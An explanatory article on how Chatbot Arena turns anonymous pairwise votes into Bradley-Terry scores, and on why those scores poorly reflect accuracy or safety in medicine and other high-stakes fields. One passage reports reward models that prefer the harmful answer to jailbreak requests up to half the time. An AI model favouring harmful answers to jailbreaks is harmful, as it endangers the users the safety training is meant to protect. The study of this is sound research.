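# Pairwise preference voting and Bradley-Terry rankings of language models, and their limits in high-stakes domains

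## Ranking language models by asking people which answer is better

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to answer whatever a person types. Developers often release new ones, and people choosing between them need a way to compare them. One common way is to show someone two models' answers to the same request and ask which is better, a judgment called a pairwise vote. With enough votes from enough people on enough pairs of models, the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, can give each language model a single score, and these scores rank the models.

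The largest public site for such votes opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research collective behind it, gave it its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and it became known as LMArena. The founders turned the project into a company in 2025, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Because "Arena" now means both the company and the site, Chatbot Arena remains the clearer name for the site.

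### One vote, step by step

Suppose a tenant wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The tenant opens the site's Battle Mode and types the request. The site supplies no questions of its own, so users choose the subject, wording and language. Two models each write a letter, and the site shows the letters side by side without the models' names.

The tenant reads both answers and chooses one of four buttons. Two name a winner, and the other two, "tie" and "both are bad", are for people who cannot decide (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). A user who is still unsure can also ask the two models for a shorter or firmer letter and vote later. Few people go on for long, and in the data up to January 2024 the average conversation had 1.3 turns, where a turn is one request and its reply.

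The models' names appear only after the vote. If the tenant continues the same chat, the next answers come from a newly drawn pair of models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026.

The ranking uses only votes people cast while the models' names are hidden. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, or chat with one model alone, but Arena's *FAQ* states that nothing from those modes counts towards the public ranking. Models' answers sometimes reveal their identity, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations containing names such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". A few models appear under codenames even after the vote because their developers are testing them before release.

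Nobody asks the tenant to give a reason. Chiang and colleagues chose this deliberately because they thought it difficult to hold many different people to one consistent grading scheme, and much easier to have them compare two answers. As a result, a vote for the friendlier letter looks the same in the data as a vote for the letter that gets tenancy law right.

### Why the method appeared in 2023

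The usual test for a language model is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. A program marks the replies cheaply, and anyone can repeat the test and get the same result. This works well enough for multiple-choice exams and school mathematics, but badly for the boiler letter, because no answer key can list every acceptable letter.

After the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, comparing language models became a practical problem. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, described new instruction-following models arriving every week, many of them free to download, with no good way to compare them on open-ended requests. Chiang and colleagues later criticized tests with fixed questions. The questions stay the same for years and end up in the text that models learn from, so a high score may reflect memory. The tests also stop distinguishing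 between models once they can answer nearly every question, and for some complex tasks nobody can write down a definitive right answer.

In an earlier project, the same group had used GPT-4 instead of human judges, both to write the questions and to grade the replies. Zheng and colleagues did not think this gave them a scalable ranking. They wanted a system that could handle more models than anyone could test in every pairing, place a new model after relatively few trials, and produce one order for all of them. Chess federations had long handled a similar problem with Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. The first ranking used the Elo system directly. The site later moved to Bradley-Terry scores, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation.

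That first ranking used 4,700 votes, collected over about a week, and covered nine models. Vicuna-13B, which the organisers had built themselves, came first with 1169 points, and StableLM, from Stability AI, came last with 858. Hiding the models' names was a fairly good safeguard against bias towards the organisers' own model, since voters could have favoured Vicuna on purpose only if they recognised its style.

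### The case for preference voting

Fresh questions are probably the method's greatest advantage. In June 2025 LMArena said that around 70 percent of prompts each month were new, and concluded that no developer could predict what its model would face. That conclusion is a little too strong, because some 30 percent of prompts are not new, and a developer who cannot foresee the questions may still learn what kind of answer tends to win. But developers cannot memorise an answer key, the standard way to spoil a fixed test, because the method has none.

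The prompts are also varied. Chiang and colleagues found about 600 topic clusters, from poetry to database queries, and the largest held only 1 percent of the prompts. Users wrote in more than 100 languages, although 77 percent of the conversations were in English.

Voters are unpaid, but they get free use of models, some of which would otherwise cost money. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast roughly 240,000 votes. A well-known collection of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic held more conversations, roughly 339,000, but they came from only 143 people writing in a single language.

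Chiang and colleagues checked whether unpaid strangers vote sensibly. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then the top model, and one of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote which, and looked up factual claims. Each comparison took them 3 to 5 minutes, so judging all 240,000 battles this way would have taken 12,000 to 20,000 hours. The crowd agreed with an individual student 73 to 83 percent of the time. Two students agreed with each other 79 percent of the time for one pair of models and 90 percent for the other.

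The crowd did nearly as well as the students, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Voters also chose the weaker model more often than the students did. GPT-4-Turbo won 81 percent of the crowd's votes against Llama-2-13B, compared with 89 and 87 percent of the two students' votes. The check shows that ordinary users can usually pick out the better model when one is plainly stronger. It is much weaker evidence about close contests, and it has little bearing on specialist questions, because the "experts" were students with a search engine, not doctors or lawyers.

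### Size and standing

Chatbot Arena, which began as a student project, reached 3 million votes in April 2025, according to Arena. LMArena counted 50 million in January 2026, and in June the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations, with more than 10 million visitors a month. The January figure includes votes on images, video, web search and web design as well as text, so the ranking of text models rests on fewer votes than the total. The June figures work out to only about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because much of the chatting happens outside Battle Mode.

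Eight months after Arena began selling evaluations, largely to the firms whose models it ranks, Angelopoulos reported revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, noted that this income depends on how much customers use the service, not on fixed subscriptions. In October 2026 Arena announced a further $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

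Developers' use of the ranking in advertising is a better measure of its standing. When Google introduced Gemini 3 in November 2025, its announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, listed the model's first place on the site, with a score of 1501, before its results on academic exams. A month later, the French company Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 3 and reported that it ranked second among open models that do not reason at length before answering and sixth among open models overall. Readers of such announcements will naturally take a high rank to mean that the model is good.

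Other organisations have copied the format. The French government runs Compar:IA, where members of the public compare pairs of unnamed models. MedArena takes its votes from clinicians, and MOOVE also has clinicians judge models' answers to medical questions. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, runs SEAL Showdown, which in March 2026 ranked 26 model versions on roughly 7,400 to 23,800 votes each.

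### From "preferred" to "accurate" or "safe"

An answer can do well on one criterion, such as accuracy, and badly on another, such as harmlessness, clarity or completeness. Separating these criteria hardly matters for the boiler letter. If the voter likes the letter and sends it, it has more or less done its job, and the voter is the best judge of that.

Suppose a user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what to take for back pain. One model writes a warm, well-organised reply that recommends ibuprofen. The other rambles, but warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. A user who already knew about the danger would vote for the second reply, but would also have had less need to ask. A user who didn't know might easily choose the first, and the site would count that vote the same as a vote about a poem.

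High-stakes domains are fields in which one wrong answer can cause serious harm, such as medicine, law, finance and mental health. Chatbot Arena was not originally a test for these fields, and its early data contain little from them. The topic cluster for medical queries made up 0.4 percent of the prompts that Chiang and colleagues sorted. They expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that the prompts might not reflect specialised uses. LMArena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, later named law and medicine in its January funding announcement, both among the professional uses that its data could help people understand and among the fields in which it sells evaluations.

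A model's overall rank is a poor guide to its performance in any single field, since one model's lead over another can depend heavily on the subject. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53 percent on film recommendations. The samples are small and the judge was closely related to one of the models, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

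People's preference for one model's answers supports the claim that those answers are more accurate or safer only under certain conditions. For accuracy, the inference seems sound if voters can recognise errors, let those errors decide their votes, and cast enough votes in the field in question. If any of these conditions fails, a model may rise in the ranking because of its other merits, and readers cannot tell this from its score.

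Arena, the company that runs the site, acknowledged in July 2026 that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct, because checking facts by hand is slow. It used automated search agents to check more than 2 million claims from real conversations, and found only a weak positive correlation between how much people liked a model and how accurate the model was. A long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote even if it contains mistakes that a shorter one would have avoided.

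Safety has to be judged separately from accuracy, because an accurate answer can still do harm. Correctly stating the fatal dose of a common painkiller might be appropriate for a pharmacy student but disastrous for someone in despair. Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their study focused on helpfulness and overlooked safety, and that evaluating safety would require a parallel mechanism.

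## How the Bradley-Terry model turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026 covered 427 language models and about 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Those models form roughly 91,000 possible pairs, many of which have never been compared because the older model left the site before the newer one arrived. Counting wins would also be misleading, since a model can build up a good record against weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model deals with both problems by assuming that the odds of one model beating another depend only on the difference between their scores. Two models can then be compared through the opponents they have in common.

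### The formula

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for his work on set theory, had described it in 1929 as a way to rank chess players, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) credits both. If model i has the score s_i and model j has the score s_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

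where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each side a 50 percent chance.

The score gap s_i − s_j equals the log-odds that model i beats model j, which is the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. A model that wins 60 percent of the time against another has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so its score is higher by ln 1.5, about 0.405.

Adding score gaps therefore means multiplying odds. Suppose people compare A with B a hundred times and prefer A in 60, then compare B with C a hundred times and prefer B in 60. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 in each case, so under the model A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A should then beat C 69 percent of the time (2.25/3.25), although nobody has compared the two. Real votes do not always match this prediction.

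Now suppose a fourth model, D, meets only C and wins 60 of 100 votes. D has won 60 percent of its votes and B only 50 percent, because B also faced A. But B and D did equally well against C, so they get the same score.

### Finding the scores

For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each vote that people actually cast. Multiplying all these probabilities together gives the likelihood, and the fitted scores are those that make the likelihood as large as possible. In practice, software works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

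log-likelihood = sum over all i and j of w_ij × ln P(i beats j)

Here w_ij is the number of votes in which i beat j. For A and B alone, the sum is 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that A wins. The sum is largest at p = 0.6, the share of votes that A won.

Chiang and colleagues described the same calculation as minimising cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The calculation is an ordinary logistic regression in which each vote is one row of data, with 1 for one of the two models, −1 for the other and 0 for all the rest.

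With many models, no formula gives the scores directly, so the software improves them step by step. It stops when each model's predicted number of wins against the rivals it faced equals its actual number. For a given list of equally weighted battles, the scores therefore depend only on each model's total wins, and a win over the leader adds no more than a win over the weakest model. Facing stronger rivals still raises a model's score for the same number of wins, because the formula predicts fewer wins against them.

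The votes determine only the gaps between scores. Adding 50 to every score changes neither the gaps nor the predicted probabilities. Each fit therefore sets the overall level by convention, so scores from separate fits can't be compared. In a sample calculation included with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1124 points. On the public table of November 2026, IBM's much weaker Granite 4.1 8B has 1305 points. The two fits set the overall level differently, so the difference between these scores is meaningless.

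### From scores to win rates

The fitted scores are small numbers such as 0.405, so the site converts them to a scale familiar from chess:

displayed score = 1000 + 400 × s / ln 10

One unit of s is about 174 points. This conversion, which Arena calls purely cosmetic, doesn't change the predictions. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent win rate. A lead of 200 points gives a win rate of 76 percent, 100 points gives 64 percent, 50 points gives 57 percent, and 10 points gives 51.4 percent. Between closely matched models, every 7 points adds about one percentage point to the win rate.

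The top models in the text ranking are very close on this measure. The table below uses scores for 23 to 29 November 2026 from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column applies the formula to the gap between each model's score and the leader's.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
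| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
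| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

Only 26 points separate first place from tenth, so voters comparing those two models should prefer the first-place model only slightly more than half the time. Even large gaps leave the weaker model with a fair number of wins. Granite 4.1 8B is 222 points behind the leader, and the formula still gives it about 22 percent of the votes between them.

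### What happens to ties

The Bradley-Terry formula allows only two outcomes, but voters can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, which covers data from such votes, codes a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. A tie then has the same effect on the likelihood as one win and one loss at half weight each, which pulls the two scores together.

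The win rates above therefore count each tie as half a win. In mid-November, Arena's ordinary table listed 4,273 votes in Gemini 4 Carbon's battles, and a version without ties listed 3,309, so about 23 percent of the votes were ties. If that share also applied to Carbon's battles with the tenth model, about 42 out of 100 voters would prefer Carbon, 35 would prefer its rival and 23 would choose neither.

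Leaving ties out spreads the scores further apart. In the mid-November tables, the gap between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36. Neither version is simply the right one, because the scores with ties measure how often a model comes out ahead when ties are split evenly, while the scores without them measure how often it wins when people choose a winner.

Counting ties as half-wins also treats every tie as a sign that the two models are equally strong. Sometimes it is. But two models of very different ability will both get an easy question right, and both may fail a very hard one. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* criticises the Elo system because it does not account for ties. One long-standing alternative, the Rao-Kupper model, adds a threshold, η, that a model has to clear to win outright:

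P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j − η)))

The probability of a tie is 1 minus both models' chances of winning. With η at 0.51, two equally strong models tie a quarter of the time. The threshold lets the formula predict ties, but it makes them most likely between models with similar scores, so it does not account for questions that are too easy or too hard.

### How this differs from Elo

News reports often call the site's scores Elo ratings, after its original system. Elo relies on the same formula for the chance of winning but updates the ratings after every game. In the version in Scorio, a software package for rankings, the rule is

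new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models both start at 1000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. After the first vote, the winner has 1016 and the loser 984. The second vote moves the ratings by about 17.5 points, more than the first, because the lower-rated model wins. The models end at about 998.5 and 1001.5, with the more recent winner ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and gives the two models the same score.

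Elo's sensitivity to recent results makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, a 2025 study that ran its own arena for models in Basque, attributes the popularity of Bradley-Terry scores for ranking language models to their stability and to the method's assumption that a model's performance stays constant. Arena says that online scores never converge on a fixed answer, which is a drawback but also lets them follow a changing situation.

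Assuming constant performance is reasonable for a model its developer leaves unchanged. But if a service changes while keeping its name, a Bradley-Terry fit averages the old and new versions, and someone has to decide which votes to keep. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in the coding, vision, document and search rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards.

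### Margins of error

A different sample of votes would have produced slightly different scores, so the site publishes a confidence interval around each one. Until July 2025 it calculated these intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing votes, fits the scores to each sample and measures how much they vary. It then switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which Arena found to give nearly the same intervals with far less computation. Chiang and colleagues had already recommended a "sandwich" estimate of the variance, which remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula does not describe the votes exactly.

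Anyone can inspect the current method in *Arena-Rank*, the free Python package that LMArena uses to produce its public rankings. It runs more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced, which nobody had maintained since the project became a company. In the package's sample calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about 6.5 points either side of the score. Outsiders can repeat this calculation but not the one behind the live rankings, because the company releases only a fraction of its votes.

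For a model compared mostly with others of about its own strength, the margin should be roughly 680 points divided by the square root of its number of votes. For Gemini 4 Carbon, with 4,255 votes, this gives 10 points, which matches the table. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. A score based on few votes is very imprecise. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a December table with only 52,096 votes in total, the top model had 179 votes and a margin of 47 points, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 38.

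These intervals account only for random variation in which votes were sampled. If most voters share a bias, collecting more votes narrows the interval around a biased score.

### Reading ranks from intervals

LMArena uses the intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks, called its rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

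Gemini 4 Carbon had 1526 points in mid-November, with an interval from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lay entirely above that, so its best possible rank was 1. Only two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, had intervals that reached above 1516, so its worst possible rank was 3. Muse Spark 1.3, in tenth place that week according to IT之家, had possible ranks from 4 to 21.

The site used to show only each model's best possible rank, which favoured new models because their few votes gave them wide intervals. The current table sorts models by score and shows the spread beside it. This is fairer, but readers can easily ignore the spread, and announcements tend to mention only the rank.

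Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to test whether the models differ. Carbon led Muse Wonder by 15 points, and their margins of 10 and 6 add up to 16, so the intervals overlap. But both scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, the margin for the gap is the square root of 10² + 6², or about 12 points, which is less than Carbon's lead. However, a table with 427 intervals at the 95 percent level should contain about 21 that miss the true score, and readers can't tell which.

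### Which models meet, and which votes count

Chiang and colleagues favored pairs of models for which another vote was likely to reduce uncertainty the most, rather than choosing pairs purely at random. Under the current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model usually has the same chance of selection, though the company can adjust this to protect the ranking or improve the experience for users. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20 percent of battles involve only public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking. At that point its score still has a margin of error of about 21 points, nearly as large as the gap between first and tenth place.

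Some pairs of models meet much more often than others, so the regression weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing occurs. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, the weighting would hardly matter, since any mix of opponents would lead to the same scores on average. When the formula is only approximately right, a model's score depends partly on which opponents it has faced. The weights then stop the most common pairings from dominating, though they also widen the intervals. Arena states that the weights keep scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. That seems too strong, because no weight can replace the missing votes between models that were never on the site together.

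The company also removes some votes before fitting the scores. Since July 2025 it has limited how many times the most repeated prompts can count, which excludes about 10 percent of votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

In May 2026 Arena added a new source of votes. Votes from ordinary chats with a single model still do not count, but the site had begun turning 10 percent of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it now includes those votes. They favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the regression:

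log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + position effect + same-company effect

The fit estimates the size of each effect along with the scores, so a model does not gain points from appearing on the left. Arena adjusts for response length and formatting in the same way.

These new battles also added longer and harder prompts and more programming to the mix behind the scores. A model that is good at programming may therefore have gained points without improving. Gemini 4 Carbon's 1527 points are a forecast of the share of votes it would win against the models now in the ranking, on the prompts Chatbot Arena's users now send, with those users as judges. The scores don't measure how good any model's answers are in absolute terms, because votes determine only the gaps between models. If every model in the ranking gave dangerous medical advice equally often, the table could look the same as if none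 did.

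## What is lost when several criteria become one vote

A vote records only which answer the voter chose, so no later calculation can recover what they thought of each answer's accuracy, harmlessness, clarity or completeness.

### How voters weigh the criteria

Suppose a user who mentions a past eating disorder asks how to fast for five days. Answer A is a clear, thorough plan. Answer B has less detail, but it explains why fasting is risky for this user and suggests calling a doctor first. The table rates both answers from −2 to +2, the scale clinicians use on the medical platform MOOVE. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) counts any rating of −1 or lower as a clinically meaningful failure.

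| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1 | +1 |
| Harmlessness | −1 | +1 |
| Clarity | +2 | +1 |
| Completeness | +2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

A simple model of the vote assumes that the voter multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. The difference between the two totals is then the log-odds that A wins. Accuracy drops out because both answers have the same rating for it:

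log-odds that A wins = −2 × w_harmlessness + 1 × w_clarity + 2 × w_completeness

If every weight is 1, the log-odds are 1, and A wins 73 percent of the votes despite failing on harmlessness. If voters give harmlessness a weight of 2 and leave the other weights at 1, the log-odds are −1, and A wins 27 percent.

The vote share can't be used to calculate how voters weighed the criteria. Voters who care only about clarity would also give A 73 percent, and so would voters who give harmlessness and completeness twice the weight of clarity. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell whether voters overlooked the danger or noticed it and thought the extra detail was worth it.

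Researchers can estimate how much each criterion counts towards a vote when they have ratings as well as votes. On MOOVE, for example, length, clarity and completeness explained clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Chatbot Arena collects no such ratings, so Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They measured how closely these labels matched the votes, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The score was 0.17 for more structured formatting, 0.16 for greater length, 0.11 for factual correctness, 0.10 for confidence, and −0.05 both for admitting limits or uncertainty and for refusing to answer.

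These values are all small, and Findeis and colleagues warn that a correlation doesn't show what voters intended. A refusal may lose because the request was harmless, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), an analysis of seven collections of human feedback, found that the site's users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

Asking people about their priorities doesn't settle how to weight the criteria either. In PRISM, a public dataset, 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities mattered to them, then scored answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. On average, they rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared answers to the same prompt and found that an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher, while cautious phrases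 made almost no difference. On average, people who said they valued a quality more did not give significantly more weight to the text feature meant to represent it.

People may still have reported their priorities accurately. Counting cautious phrases is a poor way to measure safety, and the counts barely matched participants' own views of how safe an answer was. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people did favour models that were strong in the qualities they said they valued. Stated priorities are therefore somewhat informative, but too vague to determine the weights. The weights also varied with the subject. In conversations about controversial topics, for instance, participants gave more weight to length and penalised refusals less.

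### A dangerous answer costs one vote

Suppose voters notice every danger and always vote against it. Models X and Y answer the same 100 questions. X's answers are slightly better written on 95 questions and dangerous on the other 5, while Y's answers are all safe. X wins 95 to 5, which puts it about 511 points ahead, far more than the gap between first and tenth place in the November ranking.

If X had lost those 5 votes because of spelling mistakes instead, the votes would be the same, so any method that uses only votes would produce the same scores. More careful voters wouldn't help, because nobody can vote against an answer more than once.

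Suppose model X gives slightly better-written answers than another model to 95 of 100 questions, and dangerous answers to the other 5. X is the better choice only if a dangerous answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a better-written answer does good. If it does 100 times as much, X's answers bring 95 units of benefit and 500 units of harm.

Putting more weight on harmlessness doesn't solve this. It makes a dangerous answer more likely to lose, but once the answer loses more than 99 percent of the time, adding more weight changes almost nothing.

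Dangerous answers on rarely discussed subjects affect a model's score even less. Medical queries made up 0.4 percent of prompts in Chatbot Arena's early data. At that share, a model that lost every medical vote and won half of the rest would still win 49.8 percent overall. Its score would fall by about 1.4 points, less than the margin of error of any model in the November top ten.

### The better of two bad answers

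A patient with arthritis asks how often to take methotrexate, which is normally taken once a week for that condition. One model recommends every day and the other recommends every other day. Either schedule could kill the patient. A voter who knows this might still choose the second answer as less dangerous, and that model's rating would rise as much as if it had beaten a good answer from the same rival.

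Voters on Chatbot Arena can choose "both are bad", and they did so in 17 percent of votes between May 2023 and August 2024. Counting these votes as ties gives two dangerous answers the same effect on the scores as two excellent ones. Other analysts drop these votes, as Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) did in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*.

Votes that reject both answers show a change that the scores can't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from that period on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

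Since the models had not changed, the cause had to be the questions, the site or the voters. Chen and colleagues still found the rise when they looked only at easy English questions, when they looked only at periods between changes to the site's interface, and when they compared the same voters over time. Newcomers in 2024 were also stricter from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. The most likely explanation is that people expected more as models improved, although they may also have become better at spotting faults. The public data identify voters only by network address, so some of those counted as one voter may have been several people.

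Chen and colleagues describe a voter who picks the better of two answers, or rejects both if neither reaches a quality threshold. If the answers have qualities of 6 and 4, a voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first, but the same voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. The first answer is still better by the same amount, so a ranking that depends only on relative quality does not show that the voter has become stricter. The real votes showed much the same pattern. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month.

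Models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would have scored about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of this period as at the start, in 20.6 percent of battles compared with 19.4 percent. A Bradley-Terry ranking can show that newer models beat older ones, but not whether users find the newer ones good enough.

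A hospital or law firm has to settle that question before it compares models. It also needs a threshold that doesn't change with voters' expectations, since a wrong dose is equally dangerous whatever voters expect.

### When voters want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data, such as the voter's income or the criterion the voter had in mind. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fit to the pooled votes of people with different hidden contexts ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, spread evenly over all pairs.

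The theorem makes sense because the fit matches each model's predicted wins to its actual wins. If all models face the same opponents equally often, a model with more wins must get a higher score.

Suppose 60 percent of voters want as much detail as possible and rank three models in the order A, B, C. The other 40 percent want caution and rank them B, C, A.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
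|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B has the highest average and ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of the Borda count. If C and its votes were removed from the site, A would move into first place without winning any new votes.

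Putting B first may be sensible, since nobody ranks it last. But the choice between a majority's favourite and a broadly acceptable compromise depends on values, and here the formula determines the outcome without anyone discussing that choice.

Pooling can also hide a large benefit to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant makes 80 percent of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20 percent better off by 50 units each, the average gain is 9.2 units per user. The answer that omits the grant still wins 80 percent of the votes and leads by about 241 points.

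Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled ranking does match the order of average benefit if the differences between voters act like random noise that affects every option in the same way. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the disagreement concerns one answer in particular. A further theorem shows that no method can recover the order of average benefit from people's comparisons in every case, however many comparisons they make.

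The same researchers measured the effect of combining votes on two criteria. They used Anthropic's collection of human preferences, in which some votes are for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. They trained reward models on these votes to predict which answer people prefer, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are requests written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

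| Votes used for training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained only on harmlessness votes did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. Mixing in helpfulness votes restored most of this ability. But the mixed data no longer showed which votes were about safety, and the model trained on it preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks.

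Two very different groups of people can produce identical pooled votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In a divided population, 60 percent of people rank the models from a to f and 40 percent rank them in reverse, so the model earlier in the alphabet wins every matchup 60 to 40. In a mixed population, ten equal factions have ten different rankings, chosen so that every matchup has the same result as before. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks the models from a to f in both cases.

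If everyone then tries the top three models, all users in the mixed population find their favourite among them, but 40 percent of users in the divided population find only the three they like least.

Checking the fit would at least reveal a problem, since a chain of 60–40 wins from model a down to model f implies that a should have a much larger lead over f. But it wouldn't reveal the cause. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that real votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the scores imply. They name differences between voters as one possible reason, but the site's data cannot separate the effect of those differences from that of similar answers.

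Haghtalab and colleagues use a test called local stability to check whether a ranking leaves out a large group. A list of the top k models passes if no more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the divided population, the top three of a, b and c fails because 40 percent of users prefer f to all three, which is above the limit of one third.

To apply the test to real models, they simulated users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 kinds of prompt in LMArena's data. When users within each cluster mostly agreed, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five failed the test. With more variation within the clusters, only the top five failed, and with the most variation, every list passed. Because the users were simulated, these results show that the problem can arise with realistic rankings, but not how common it is.

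Haghtalab and colleagues also proved that another method can, with high probability, find a list of k models such that no more than about 16/k of users prefer any one model outside the list to all k. This bound is uninformative for lists of 16 or fewer models, because 16/k is then at least 100 percent. In the simulation, however, the method's rankings passed the test at every list length.

Language seems to divide real voters more than the type of task does. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Votes in one language or language family produced much larger score gaps than random groups of votes did, which suggests that people using the same language tend to agree. Grouping votes by task had little effect, so it is less certain that clusters built from kinds of prompt, like those in the simulation, capture the disagreements that matter most.

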